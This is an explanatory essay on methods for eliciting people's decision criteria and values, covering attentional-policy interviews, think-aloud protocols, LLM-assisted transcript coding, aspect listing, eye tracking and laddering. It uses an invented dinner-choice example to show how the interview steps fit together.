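Different criteria can lead to the same slogan. Klingefjord and colleagues describe someone who argues that flat organisations are right and hierarchies are wrong. He may value hearing out people with little power, or he may value efficiency and think large hierarchies are inefficient. He may also have picked up the opinion from the people around him. Two people who agree about hierarchy could therefore attend to different things when they run a meeting.

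The wording of the question matters too. Klingefjord and colleagues criticise an earlier project, Collective Constitutional AI, in which members of the public proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot. They are right that winning principles such as "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing" are vague, and that some are hardly values at all. But the organisers had asked people to help pick rules for a chatbot, so it isn't surprising that people proposed rules.

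### From one episode to a list of criteria

The interviewer should ask about one real choice that the person has already made. The person can then report a memory, such as "I rang the Lebanese place on Thursday", rather than a theory about themselves, such as "I generally like quiet places". A recent choice that took a few minutes works best. A career change involves hundreds of choices, so the interviewer should pick one, such as deciding one evening to answer a recruiter's email.

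Next, she establishes the context by asking who was involved, what the occasion was and what the person already knew. This helps the person remember, and the context should be recorded because a criterion may apply only in some kinds of situation. "Dinner with Daniel on the 13th" is too narrow to be a context and "seeing people" is too broad. The person is usually the best judge of how broad the description should be, so the interviewer can suggest one and let him correct it.

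Then the interviewer asks which options came to mind, in what order, and what happened to each one. She should include options the person dismissed at once and options of a different kind, such as staying at home. The person may have forgotten why he rejected most of them by the time he explains his final choice.

For each option, she asks "What did you notice about it?" rather than "Why didn't you go there?", which invites people to defend themselves. She also asks what he was looking for before he had any options, since that was when he decided what to pay attention to.

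The last job is to make vague words specific. The two friends who both claimed to value honesty were attending to different things, and in a talk about their work, Klingefjord and colleagues described another way of being honest, justifying one's statements with rigorous methods. *Two Types of ...*, an exercise in *Values-Based Data Science & Design*, trains people to notice such differences by having them take a vague word, think of two contexts in which it could be someone's value, and write a different attentional policy for each.

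An interviewer can test whether an answer is specific enough by asking herself whether a stranger could use it to tell which of the same options meet the criterion. "Quiet" passes for some purposes, but "good atmosphere" doesn't.

### Dinner with an old friend

Edelman planned to append an interview transcript to his 2021 paper, but the August draft has only a placeholder for it. An invented case can show how the steps fit together.

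Suppose you are interviewing Hannah. Three weeks ago she had dinner with Daniel, a friend she had barely spoken to for two years, and she chose the restaurant. You ask where she was when she chose it. "On the sofa, Thursday night," she says. "He'd texted to say he was in town on Sunday and did I want to eat somewhere. I had a map open on my phone." You ask what came to mind first. "The bistro by the station, because I always think of it. But it's shut on Sunday evenings. Then the tapas bar, because that's where we used to go."

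You ask what happened to the tapas bar. "I remembered the noise," Hannah says. "You have to lean in and shout. We'd have ended up watching the football." You ask where she looked next, and she says she considered a ramen place. She likes it, but it only gives you a table for ninety minutes. "I could just see us getting to the point and the bill arriving." She ruled out the pizzeria because Daniel has coeliac disease and she doesn't trust the kitchen there.

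"There was somewhere on the river as well," she says, "but it's forty pounds for a main course." You ask whether that was too much for her. "For him. He's out of work, and he'd have insisted on paying half." After that she found the Lebanese restaurant, which was open, cheap and quiet, didn't hurry anyone, and had plenty that Daniel could eat.

You now have five criteria, and the restaurant she chose meets all of them. Before stopping, you ask whether she thought of anywhere that wasn't a restaurant. She says, "My flat, for about a second. I could have cooked." She rejected her flat even though it also met all five criteria: it was available on Sundays, it cost almost nothing, it was quiet, nobody would have asked them to leave, and she could cook without gluten.

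You then make the mistake of asking a leading question: "Was that because you wanted the evening to feel special?" Hannah says, "Yes, I suppose so. It had been two years." You supplied the answer, and all she had to do was agree. If you write down "special", her list may include a criterion she never used.

To repair it, you take the word back and ask again without suggesting an answer. "'Special' was my word, so forget it. When you pictured him at your flat, what did you notice?" Hannah takes a while to reply. "Him at my table with my food in front of him. I didn't go to his dad's funeral, and I was going to say sorry. He'd have had to be nice about it, because he was my guest." You ask how she had pictured the Lebanese place. "There's a table in the corner at the back, so nobody would hear. If he was angry he could be angry. He could go outside for a bit."

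You ask her to say in her own words what she was looking for. "Somewhere I could say it properly," she says, "and he wouldn't have to make it all right."

| Criterion | How it came up |
|---|---|
| Open on Sunday evening | The bistro was shut |
| Affordable | Daniel couldn't easily pay half at the place on the river |
| Quiet enough to talk | They would have had to shout in the tapas bar |
| No pressure to leave | The ramen place limits tables to ninety minutes |
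| Food the friend can eat | She didn't trust the pizzeria with coeliac disease |
| Room to say something difficult | At her flat, Daniel would have had to be a polite guest |

Hannah considered her flat for only about a second, but you learned more from her rejecting it than from the restaurant she chose. Rejecting an option that meets every criterion on the list suggests that the list is incomplete. You still had to ask her what was missing, because the flat might simply have been a mess.

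Hannah thought of the bistro and the tapas bar out of habit and old affection, much as the dental patients thought of food they liked. So you learn more from her reasons for dropping them than from the fact that she thought of them.

### When the person gives a slogan or gets stuck

Hannah remembered her evening well and talked about it freely, but many people need more help. Klingefjord and colleagues built a chatbot on GPT-4 that asked people what ChatGPT should consider when answering a contentious question. Some people began with a slogan, and the chatbot tried to steer them towards choices they had made themselves. The researchers instructed it to use one or more of four strategies.

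One of their contentious questions came from a parent whose ten-year-old refuses to do his homework. Suppose a participant responds, "Kids need discipline." An interviewer could use the invented answers below.

| Strategy | When to use it | What to ask | A usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar choices | Usually first | What do you pay attention to when you choose by this value? | "Whether he's stuck or just putting it off." |
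| The good behind a rule | The person gives a rule or slogan | What good thing is the rule there to make possible, and what do you attend to when you decide that it's right? | "He finds out he can do hard things. I look for the first one he gets right on his own." |
| The person's history | The person can't answer | When did you live by this, and what did you pay attention to then? | "When my daughter gave up the piano, I listened for tunes she still hummed." |
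| An admired role model | The person can't think of a story | Who do you admire for this, and what would they pay attention to? | "My maths teacher. She watched our faces to see who was lost." |

Each usable answer names something the parent can look or listen for. "Better marks" wouldn't be usable, because it states a goal without saying what she attends to while pursuing it. "He should do as he's told" wouldn't be either, because it is a rule, and two parents who enforce it may be watching for different things.

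Asking for the good behind a rule is risky because the question assumes there is some good to find. In *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, Edelman and Klingefjord (2023) say their process gets underneath "bad values" such as "making the suckers pay". The interviewer looks for a motive that other people can relate to, such as taking agency over one's situation, and the person being interviewed has to agree that it captures what they meant.

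This may well be true of many people who talk that way. But suppose a landlord really did look for tenants who didn't know their rights. If the interviewer writes down only that he wanted agency over his situation, she has replaced the criterion he used with a nicer one. That might be acceptable to someone collecting values to guide a chatbot, but not to someone who wants to know how the landlord chose. She should write down the ugly criterion first, then look for a deeper one.

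Asking about role models carries a different risk. *Wisdom Moves*, an exercise from Edelman's online textbook, warns that the admired person may be an image that the interviewee uses to put pressure on themselves. Someone can also admire a teacher's attentiveness without ever copying it. So an answer about a role model only suggests what the interviewee's own criteria might be, and the natural follow-up is to ask when they last did what they admire in that person.

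*Wisdom Moves* suggests further questions for people who are stuck. In its example, Maxi's ex-boyfriend walked into her yoga class and ignored her. She kept glancing over, hoping for a smile, and went home frustrated. She might have cared about connection with him, about not being overwhelmed by her feelings, or about concentrating on her yoga, so the interviewer shouldn't guess. The interviewer can ask about other times when Maxi felt that kind of frustration, about times that went better, or about what Maxi would tell herself to keep in mind if she could go back. If people are under outside pressure, the interviewer can ask what they would focus on if they couldn't lose their job or had all the time they needed.

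These questions get people talking, but most are about how the episode could have gone better. In the real class, Maxi attended to her ex-boyfriend. If she now says she would like to notice her breathing, she has described what she wishes she had attended to. That may be one of her values, perhaps an important one, but the interviewer should record it separately from what she attended to at the time.

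The riskiest suggestion is that interviewers mention their own values. An interviewer might say that being authentic, for her, means sharing feelings in a way that resonates in her body, and then ask whether it's like that for the other person or whether they notice other things. *Wisdom Moves* recommends this because it gives people something to disagree with, but a polite or tired person will just agree. Offering two contrasting descriptions would probably lead people less than offering one, because people can't simply agree with both.

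### Checking that a policy is real

Suppose Hannah says she often looks for ways to give people room for difficult conversations. She is now claiming to have an attentional policy, which is more than having used the criterion once. Edelman proposes two follow-up questions to check this.

First, the interviewer asks about recent moments in the relevant context, and what options the person found by following the policy. Someone with a policy of being vulnerable should be able to name several opportunities for it that they recently considered, including some they didn't take. Hannah might say that she suggested a walk to her sister, who finds it easier to talk when they aren't facing each other, and that she thought of raising her mother's will on a drive home but decided against it. The opportunities she passed up are useful because someone only trying to make a good impression is more likely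 to describe successes.

The second question is about limits, because Edelman expects someone with a real policy to know in detail when it applies. Hannah might say that she wouldn't do this at a birthday party, or with a colleague who prefers to settle things by email. If she said "I always do it, with everyone", that would suggest she doesn't have a real policy.

Other evidence can help. In a June draft, Edelman (2021) suggests putting the person in the context to see what they attend to or what options they find. The August paper adds that friends can sometimes vouch for a policy, since someone widely admired for their wit probably looks for witty things to say. Purchase or click data might also show whether a person shops by price or by quality.

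Klingefjord and colleagues think values in this form are somewhat harder to fake, because people only become familiar with a path of attention by regularly following it. That is plausible, and the two questions do require more than a fine-sounding word. But a good novelist could answer both for a character, and someone who has watched a close friend for years could answer both for the friend. Honest people with bad memories can also fail to answer them. Someone who resolved last week to be more honest will fail too, but rightly, because he hasn't yet made honesty a policy.

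A criterion that fails the checks stays on the list for a particular choice. Hannah, for example, may have apologised for something serious only once in her adult life. She would then have no recent options to report, but she still turned down her own kitchen because Daniel would have had to be polite there.

Edelman also uses the options a person remembers to work out which of several criteria guided their search. In his example, Janet takes a job at Soulcrushingjobs.com. She says that her children can't eat otherwise, and that she believes in taking responsibility for her family. He argues that if she had been looking for ways to take responsibility, she would have come across a wide variety of them, whereas we would expect a narrower set of options if she had been looking for any job that would feed her family.

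The length of the list is weak evidence by itself. A mother with a week's rent left may care deeply about responsibility and still consider only jobs, because nothing else would help in time. An interviewer should therefore ask what Janet would have considered if she'd had a few months to spare. Her answer would be a guess about a situation she wasn't in, so it should count for less than her memory of the real search.

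### Two other ways back to an episode

Researchers in other fields had already developed ways to interview people about a single past event. In 1988 the psychologist Gary Klein, with Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco, developed the critical decision method in a project with fire ground commanders for the US Army Research Institute. *Critical Decision Method*, on Klein's website, describes it as a retrospective interview that applies a set of questions to real, non-routine events requiring expert decisions.

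Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, describe the method as an extension of the older critical incident technique. *Critical Incident Technique*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), sets out its steps. The interviewer first asks the person to recount the incident from beginning to end. She then builds a timeline of physical events, such as alarms going off, and of what the person thought and perceived during them. She picks out points for closer analysis only after building the timeline.

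The timeline is worth borrowing. Hannah's would start with Daniel's text and list each place she looked at on the map until she booked a table. If you had drawn it up before asking about any criterion, you might have noticed a gap between the pizzeria and the Lebanese restaurant and found out about the flat sooner.

Klein's interviews were meant to learn what experts notice and know, while Edelman's are meant to learn what people care about. This difference affects which episode to choose. People remember unusual events more easily, and are less likely to have acted out of pure habit during them. But an attentional policy is something a person follows regularly, so one unusual event is poor evidence for it. An interviewer who wants to identify a policy should also ask about an ordinary occasion.

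Asking about options is also difficult with experts, who may consider only one. In what Klein calls recognition-primed decision making, an experienced commander recognises the kind of situation he faces and immediately thinks of a workable response. If the interviewer keeps pressing him for alternatives, he may invent some to be helpful. She would do better to ask what he saw that made the response seem right.

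The micro-phenomenological interview goes into much finer detail. Claire Petitmengin developed it for research on subjective experience from the "explicitation" interview of the French psychologist Pierre Vermersch. Gwiaździński and Reuter write in *Microphenomenological analysis method* that it responds to several obstacles to describing experience: people get distracted, are preoccupied with the goal of what they are doing, and can't access the experience while it is happening.

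The interviewer helps the person return to one particular moment by having them recall their surroundings, such as where they were sitting and what they could hear, until they seem to be reliving it. She then asks how the experience unfolded and avoids asking why. Her questions, typically ones like "And then what happens?", suggest as little content as possible. From time to time she repeats the account back so that the person can correct it.

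Your corrected question to Hannah did this on a small scale. It took her back to the moment when she pictured Daniel at her table, without telling her what she had noticed. Doing this for every restaurant would be tedious, and it isn't needed for something like the bistro's opening hours. It is most useful for the one or two moments when an option dropped out and the person can't immediately say what happened.

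Reliving a moment through guided evocation may also partly create a new experience rather than recover the original one. Closer To Truth's article on Petitmengin notes that whether it does is unresolved. After spending twenty minutes imagining herself back on the sofa, Hannah might describe Daniel's expression in detail, but she could have imagined some of that detail later rather than noticed it on the Thursday.

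### Human and chatbot interviewers

In 2021 Edelman hoped that hundreds of interviews would teach researchers how to automate them. He did not claim that his own interviews could gather data at the scale economists or recommender systems would need. The 2024 chatbot was a step toward automation. Klingefjord and colleagues used it to interview 500 people, as part of a process that took each person about 15 minutes.

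The Meaning Alignment Institute says its chatbot double-checks that it isn't suggesting values to people or accepting ones that only sound good. This is a sensible instruction, but the same model then conducts and judges the interview. If it tends to describe a dinner with an old friend as "special", it may also fail to question that word when Hannah agrees with it.

Edelman and Klingefjord raised the problem themselves in 2023, under the heading "Leading the Witness". They worried that the chatbot could produce records that don't represent what people really think, or even give people false values that suit whoever runs the system. They also worried that it might work better for Europeans and Americans than for Nigerians, and that it would favour people who are good at introspection. The transcript Klingefjord and colleagues published includes some leading questions.

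Human interviewers lead people too, and *Wisdom Moves* even encourages them to bring up their own values. But someone sitting opposite Hannah can hear how flat her "I suppose so" is and see that she is still thinking. A text chatbot receives only her words, and only after she sends them. However, it can ask its five-hundredth participant the same patient follow-up question as its first, which few people could do.

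Klingefjord and colleagues compared their whole process with an online voting platform, not with human interviewers, so their results don't show whether people or chatbots are better interviewers. A fair test would randomly assign people to a trained interviewer or a chatbot, have both ask about the same sort of choice, and have independent readers count the leading questions. It would also need a newer model than GPT-4. Newer models may well ask better questions, but may also make a wrong suggestion sound more convincing.

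As an easy precaution in either kind of interview, a separate model or someone who took no part in the interview can read the transcript and mark every criterion that the interviewer named before the interviewee did. In Hannah's interview, the reader would mark "special" but not the other six criteria.

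## Recording what comes to mind during a choice

Hannah considered her flat for about a second and told you about it three weeks later. If she had forgotten it, you would probably have stopped at five criteria and never heard about the apology. Researchers can rely less on memory by asking people to talk or type while they choose, or by tracking what they look at as they do.

### Thinking aloud

In a think-aloud study, people say whatever comes to mind while they work on a task. The theory behind the method, from Ericsson and Simon's *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), is that people put into words whatever they are attending to at that moment. According to the theory, this doesn't change their thinking unless the instructions make them attend to something they would otherwise have ignored. If the theory is right, a shopper who thinks aloud in front of the breakfast shelf is reporting his attentional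 path as he follows it.

Ericsson and Simon sort verbal reports into three levels, by how much mental work comes between attending to something and saying it. At Level 1, the thought is already in words and the person just says it. At Level 2, the person has to put a nonverbal thought into words, such as a mental picture of a friend at her kitchen table. At Level 3, the person has to select thoughts or produce new ones. For example, drivers who have agreed to report every traffic hazard must keep checking whether what they notice counts as one. Giving reasons is also Level 3, because people often weren't thinking about their reasons while they acted and have to work them out.

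It is better to have the shopper say everything that comes to mind and to pick out the criteria from the transcript later. Asking him to mention each criterion he uses would be a Level 3 instruction, because he would have to watch his thoughts for criteria. He might also start using a few respectable ones.

The University of Edinburgh's *think aloud design kit* includes a script for people choosing a coach on a travel website. It tells them to say everything they think from the moment they see the task until they finish it, without planning or explaining what they say, as if they were alone and talking to themselves. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, recommend some practice first, because people, especially students, are so used to explaining themselves to others. One of their warm-up tasks is to multiply 24 by 36 in one's head. Someone who does this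 properly says fragments such as "carry the 2" and "seven twenty" and doesn't explain how to multiply.

The shopper's transcript should sound similar. He might say, "Porridge, one forty, had that all week. Mango. Ooh. Two pounds, no." A coder can tell that something about the mango appealed to him before the price ruled it out, but not what. An interviewer who had the transcript would know to ask about the "ooh". Ericsson and Simon accept that such records are often incomplete, and a thought as brief as Hannah's about her flat might go unspoken.

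People also keep many of their thoughts to themselves around others. Ericsson and Simon point out that doctors who voiced every diagnosis they were considering would often frighten their patients. Adriaan de Groot avoided this problem in his studies of chess by giving strong players positions from unfamiliar games and having them think aloud while choosing the next move, with no opponent in the room. Similarly, Hannah could have thought aloud on her sofa with the map, but not while talking to Daniel.

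People may find some subjects awkward to talk about while being recorded, even when they are alone. In *Opening the black box*, Garg, Shelat and colleagues (2025) had 111 students spend 15 minutes saying whatever came to mind and another 15 thinking silently. The two sessions differed on only three of 21 qualities of thought, including how private the thoughts were, and on one of 18 topics, which was partners, intimacy, love and sex. This evidence is indirect because the students had no choice to make. Still, someone thinking aloud while picking a restaurant for an apology might well mention the menu but not the apology.

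### Whether talking changes the choice

Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, pooled 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants in total, that compared people who spoke during a task with people who did the same task silently. Thinking aloud had no detectable effect on performance (r = −0.03), even after they controlled for other factors, such as whether the task was mainly visual. But describing or explaining one's thoughts improved performance. Every procedure tended to make people slower.

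This is good support for the distinction between reporting thoughts and explaining them, but an average close to zero can hide effects in opposite directions. In *The validity of verbal protocols*, Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) had 24 students solve anagrams, do visual puzzles, add three-digit numbers and choose between gambles. Thinking aloud raised accuracy on the gambles by 20 percentage points and lowered it on the addition by 14, but the average effect over the four tasks was not significant.

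Ericsson and Simon's theory can account for trouble with the addition, because students had to hold partial sums in memory while they talked. It doesn't predict the result for the gambles. However, each figure comes from only six students, and the gambles had a correct answer that didn't depend on taste. Students were told to pick the gamble with the higher expected payoff. For example, a 32% chance of $6.90 is worth about $2.21 and a 54% chance of $4.30 about $2.32, so the second is better. Talking may have made students do the multiplication instead of guessing.

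Accuracy is also the wrong thing to measure when studying criteria, because there is no correct breakfast, and a shopper could choose equally well while attending to different things. A study of language learners is more relevant. In *Reconceptualizing Reactivity of Think-Alouds and Eye Tracking*, Godfroid and Spino (2015) gave advanced learners of English short texts containing made-up words. Thinking aloud didn't affect how well the learners understood the texts, but it slightly improved their recognition of the made-up words, perhaps because talking made them pay more attention to those words. Godfroid and Spino also warn that failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. To show that, researchers need an equivalence test, which checks whether any effect is smaller than a limit they set in advance.

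A sensible precaution is to have a second group make the same choice in silence and compare how often each group picks each option. If the people who talk buy far more porridge, talking has changed what they chose. Talking may still have changed their criteria even if both groups buy the same amount, since shoppers with quite different criteria can buy each breakfast equally often.

### Coding thousands of transcripts

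Psychologists largely stopped using the think-aloud method because transcripts take so long to code. Language models have now made large studies practical. For *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 640 people to think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. A program prompted anyone who went quiet. A speech-to-text model transcribed the recordings, and a language model turned each transcript into a graph, with a node for each set of numbers the player reached and a link for each operation that led from one set to another.

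Two of the researchers coded 50 attempts by hand, which took each about 8 hours on average. At that pace, one person would have needed 816 hours to code all 4,947 usable attempts. The language model coded them in under two hours for $74. Its coding matched the human coders' less closely than theirs matched each other's, though many of its graphs were about as close to the humans' graphs as those were to each other. The recordings themselves were a bigger problem than the coding, since nearly a fifth contained nothing relevant to the task.

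Wurgaft and colleagues also had 60 people play without being asked to talk. They solved 53% of the problems, while talkers solved 49% of the same problems. The difference fell just short of statistical significance. Talkers took about seven seconds longer per problem. The same problems were hard for both groups, so talking doesn't seem to have changed how people approached the game.

One could adapt this kind of graph to choices. Each node would be the set of options the person is still considering, and each link would be an option dropped, labelled with whatever the person said as they dropped it. But arithmetic is much easier to code than these remarks. A program can check whether a model has added 7 and 5 correctly and send back the mistakes, as Wurgaft and colleagues did, but it can't check in the same way whether a shopper who mutters "bit heavy" means the food or the bag. So human coders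 would need to check a sample of real choices before anyone relied on a model to code the rest.

Transcript length may also affect how accurately models code. In *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026), the transcripts that models coded correctly were on average 41 to 92 tokens (words or pieces of words) shorter than those they got wrong. For one theme, though, the correctly coded transcripts were longer under some prompts, possibly because the evidence was spread over the whole response. Evidence of a person's criteria can be spread out in the same way. Someone might reject three flats without saying that all three were on the ground floor, so cutting the transcript down to its "relevant" sentences could remove the only sign that they care about floor level.

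The model should also leave gaps in the transcript unfilled. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) compared model-written steps of thinking aloud with those of real learners using a tutoring program, and described the models as "overly coherent, verbose, and confident." A model asked to tidy up the shopper's transcript may therefore add a reason he never had for putting back the mango.

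Once coded, people's remarks can help researchers choose between theories of how people decide. Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, used language models to search for a mathematical model of each person's risky choices, first from behaviour alone and then with think-aloud records as well. Adding the records produced models that predicted new data better. It also changed the type of model for 69.4% of participants, with a general shift from models that compare options explicitly to models that combine everything into an overall utility. Such records might therefore help researchers tell whether a shopper is eliminating options or maximising a utility, which purchases alone can't show. Better prediction is some evidence that the records contain information about how people chose, but it doesn't show that any particular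 remark named a criterion.

### Listing aspects

In aspect listing, people type each consideration as it comes to mind during a choice, one entry at a time. Typing is easier to organise than talking and needs no transcription. Afterwards, people label each of their entries, for example as a point for or against buying. They do some of the coding themselves, so a researcher doesn't have to guess whether "it's blue" was a reason to buy.

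Johnson, Häubl and Keinan (2007), in *Aspects of Endowment*, used the procedure to study a well-known puzzle about prices. Experimenters give some people a mug and ask how much money they would want for it. They ask others to choose between a mug and various sums of money. Both groups end up with either a mug or cash, but the owners typically want at least twice as much cash. The usual explanation is loss aversion, the idea that giving something up feels worse than getting it feels good.

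Johnson and colleagues used memory to explain why owners and choosers put different prices on the same mug. In their query theory, people work out what something is worth by asking themselves a series of questions, and the answers to the first question make later answers harder to recall. Owners start with what is good about the mug and choosers with what is good about the money, so they price the mug with different considerations in mind.

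To test this, one needs a measure of which considerations came first. Number the aspects in the order the person typed them, and let n be the number of aspects. The order score, which researchers call the standardised median rank difference, is

order score = 2 × (median rank of points against − median rank of points in favour) ÷ n

Suppose an owner types that the mug holds a lot of tea, is a nice blue and fits her hand. Then she types that she has too many mugs, the cupboard is full and she could use the cash. The points in favour have ranks 1, 2 and 3 (median 2), and the points against have ranks 4, 5 and 6 (median 5). Her score is 2 × (5 − 2) ÷ 6 = 1, the highest possible. The reverse order would score −1. If she had alternated, starting with a point in favour, the medians would be 3 and 4 and the score would be one third.

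The score doesn't reflect how many points there are of each kind. With five points in favour followed by one against, the medians are 3 and 6, so the score is again 1. Whenever all the points of one kind come before all those of the other, the two medians are half the length of the list apart. Researchers should report the counts as well. They can't compute a score for someone who lists only one kind of point. The formula works for any two kinds of aspect, so researchers could use it to find out whether people tend to think of instrumental criteria before non-instrumental ones.

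Owners in the mug research had an average score of 0.62 and choosers 0.26. Both groups tended to begin with the mug's good points, but this tendency was much stronger among owners. Owners might have listed good points first because they valued the mug more, so Johnson and colleagues also controlled the order to test whether it affected price. When they had owners begin with the questions that choosers normally ask first, and choosers begin with the owners' questions, the gap between the two groups' prices disappeared. They also produced a similar gap among people who owned nothing, just by changing which question came first.

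This is better evidence than a transcript could give, because the researchers changed the order themselves and the prices changed with it. An interviewer who asks what a person liked about a flat, and only later what put them off, may likewise get a short list of drawbacks because the attractions came first. The person may care about a missing criterion but have been unable to recall it then. An interviewer who sees several people can vary the order of her questions between them.

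Query theory applies most directly when people draw on memory. If a website displays every attribute of every mug, shoppers don't need to recall anything, and the theory doesn't directly predict what they will overlook. For choices like that, researchers can track what people look at instead.

### Information boards and eye tracking

An information board is a table of options and attributes with the entries covered. The person uncovers one entry at a time, usually with a mouse, and the researcher records which entries they opened, in what order and for how long. With an eye tracker, the entries stay visible, and a camera records where the person's eyes rest and for how long.

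If the supermarket shopper used price to rule out every breakfast but porridge, we would expect him to open all three prices and then only entries about porridge. If he instead read everything about porridge, then everything about mango, he was more likely forming an overall view of each. Researchers can also use such records to test theories about comparison. In *Choice by value encoding and value construction*, Willemsen, Böckenholt and Johnson examined process-tracing data to see how loss aversion arises. They concluded that people first register losses directly, and that this leads them to make one-sided comparisons that distort how they value the attributes.

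A shopper's look at a price doesn't show why he looked. He might be short of money, take a low price as a sign of poor quality, or want a gift that looks generous. He might be checking whether the shop has overcharged him before, or a large yellow label might have caught his eye. A shopper who cares a great deal about price may also not look at all, because he already knows the price.

The researcher decides which attributes go on the board, so the method can't reveal a criterion the researcher didn't think of. A board for Hannah's dinner might have had columns for price, noise, opening hours and gluten-free dishes. It wouldn't have had one for whether Daniel would be obliged to be polite, so the criterion that ruled out her flat would have gone unrecorded even if she had opened every entry.

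To try to fill the gap, Russo and colleagues had students solve a problem silently, then replayed their eye movements over the problem and asked them to explain why they had looked where they did. The researchers called the word "why" improper because it invites people to theorise about themselves. "What were you thinking when you looked there?" would have been a better question, although students forgot or made up some of their thoughts even when they reported them immediately.

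### Who should get the kidney?

Some choices are hard to interpret even when the researcher knows every fact the person saw. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a donated kidney. Participants first said which facts about patients should count. They then made three choices, each between two patients, and discussed their reasons. Each patient's profile listed the years of life the patient would gain, dependants, obesity, expected working hours, years on the waiting list and serious past crimes.

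In the third comparison, patient A had a dependant and would gain 10 years of life, while patient B had no dependants and would gain 20. Twelve of the 20 participants chose A. Two of them gave different reasons, which a record of choices alone would not show. One chose A because the other pros and cons seemed to cancel out and A had waited longer. The other pictured A's child, and thought that with ten more years A would leave behind a young adult rather than a child.

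People can value the same feature for different reasons, and their choices may not show which reason they have. Most participants thought a patient's time on the waiting list was important. Some took it as a sign of how urgently the patient needed a kidney, and others as a measure of how long the patient had suffered on dialysis. Others thought it only fair that those who had waited longest should go first, and a few gave more than one of these reasons. If a patient had waited eight years in fairly good health, participants who cared about suffering would have much less reason to favour him, while those who cared about fairness would have just as much. Choices between the study's profiles could not distinguish these two reasons, however many choices participants made, because the profiles never described suffering separately from waiting time.

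Choices would eventually reveal other details. One participant considered whether someone had dependants but not how many, since she found the suffering enormous whether one child or two might lose a parent. She also ignored a two-year difference in waiting time when the difference in expected life was five years. An experimenter could discover both rules by varying the profiles over many comparisons, if he thought to look for them, but she explained them in a few sentences.

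The participants were explaining their reasoning rather than thinking aloud, and this had the effect that Ericsson and Simon would expect. Four of the 20 changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant as they reasoned about it, two of them when the interviewer asked for their reasons. A third had said that working hours shouldn't matter, but then used them as a sign of quality of life. Keswani and colleagues suggest that such discussion may be desirable if it brings people closer to their final preferences. That seems right for designing an allocation policy, but someone who wants to know what a person attended to should record the choice before asking for reasons, and should note any criterion that appeared only during the explanation.

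Participants revealed more in their comments on particular patients than in their answers to general questions, which supports asking about one choice at a time. Keswani and colleagues described five strategies, such as going with your gut or giving each feature a weight, and asked participants how well each described their decisions. Many chose weights, but they could say only which features weighed more, not by how much. Many also confused how they had decided with how they thought a hospital should decide. The patients were imaginary, however, and a participant who had to face the person she turned down might have attended to something else.

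### Choosing a method

A retrospective interview is the only option when the choice is already over. It is also often the best option for choices that took weeks or that people made around other people. For future choices, the table shows what each method can add.

| Method | What it records | Main weaknesses | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview afterwards | Remembered options and reasons for dropping them | People forget options and fill in reasons; the interviewer can lead them | The choice is over, private, or spread over weeks |
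| Thinking aloud | Passing thoughts, in order, including options dismissed at once | Fragments are hard to interpret; people may hold back private thoughts; talking slows them down | The person is alone and the choice takes minutes |
| Aspect listing | Considerations in the order they came to mind, with the person's own labels | Early entries can block later ones; short entries need follow-up questions | Many people face the same choice and rely on memory |
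| Information board | Which facts people open, in what order and for how long | Covers only attributes the researcher listed; gives no reasons | The options fit into a table |
| Eye tracking | Where people look and for how long | A look may mean nothing; known facts need no look; gives no reasons | The options are on display and talking would interfere |
| Explaining each choice as it is made | Reasons, thresholds and exceptions | Explaining can change the criteria and the choice | The reasons matter more than the original path of attention |

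## Asking why a criterion matters

A record of what a shopper looked at can show that he attended to price, but not why price mattered to him. The obvious way to find out is to ask him why it was important, then ask the same about his answer. Market researchers and decision analysts have both built methods on this question. They tend to assume that asking it often enough will reveal something the person wants for its own sake.

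### Climbing the ladder

In a laddering interview, the interviewer repeatedly asks why a feature matters, moving from features to consequences and from consequences to ends. Dennis Hinkle described an early form of laddering in a 1965 psychology dissertation. According to The Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology's *Laddering*, he wanted to identify people's more abstract ideas, which he thought people would be slower to change. Most market researchers follow the procedure for studying consumers in Reynolds and Gutman's *Laddering Theory, Method, Analysis, and Interpretation* (1988).

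The interviewer begins with differences between products. She might name three wine coolers and ask how two of them are alike and different from the third, or ask why the person prefers their favourite brand to their second favourite. She then asks which side of the difference the person prefers and follows with "Why is that important to you?"

People give more useful answers when they have a specific occasion in mind. When researchers asked people to compare fast-food restaurants in general, they got answers like "hamburgers versus chicken", which gave them little to follow up. So they asked about particular occasions, such as a mother stopping for lunch with her children on the way home from the shops.

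In a study of salty snacks, one woman preferred flavoured chips because they taste strong, so she eats fewer of them. Eating fewer keeps her from getting fat and gives her a better figure, which is good for her self-esteem. Her reasons form a complete ladder, from a feature of the chips to something she presumably wants for its own sake.

People often get stuck when asked why a criterion matters, and Reynolds and Gutman suggest asking about the option they didn't choose. One person said they bought 12-ounce bottles "out of habit". When the interviewer asked why not 16 ounces, they explained that the bigger bottle gets warm before they finish it, that throwing the rest away wastes money, and that they were in charge of the family budget. As with Hannah's flat, asking about the rejected option brought out more reasons than asking about the chosen one.

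Some of their other techniques are less reliable. A guest who drank wine coolers at a friend's house couldn't say why, so the interviewer asked why the friend served them. The guest thought the friend wanted to impress people, and the ladder ended in self-esteem. But this was a guess about the host's motives, so it is weak evidence of why the guest drank the coolers.

Interviews usually take 60 to 75 minutes. About three quarters of people produce two or three ladders, and the rest can't get beyond one.

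### From ten interviews to one map

The analyst first sorts the answers into attributes, consequences and values, then gives similar answers a shared code. Reynolds and Gutman coded "not too drunk", "not too tired" and "don't say dumb things" as "avoids the negatives of alcohol". With separate codes, each answer would probably have been too rare to appear in the results.

Next, the analyst counts how often each code leads to every other code and records the counts in a table called the implication matrix. A link is direct if the two answers are neighbours on a ladder and indirect if one or more answers lie between them.

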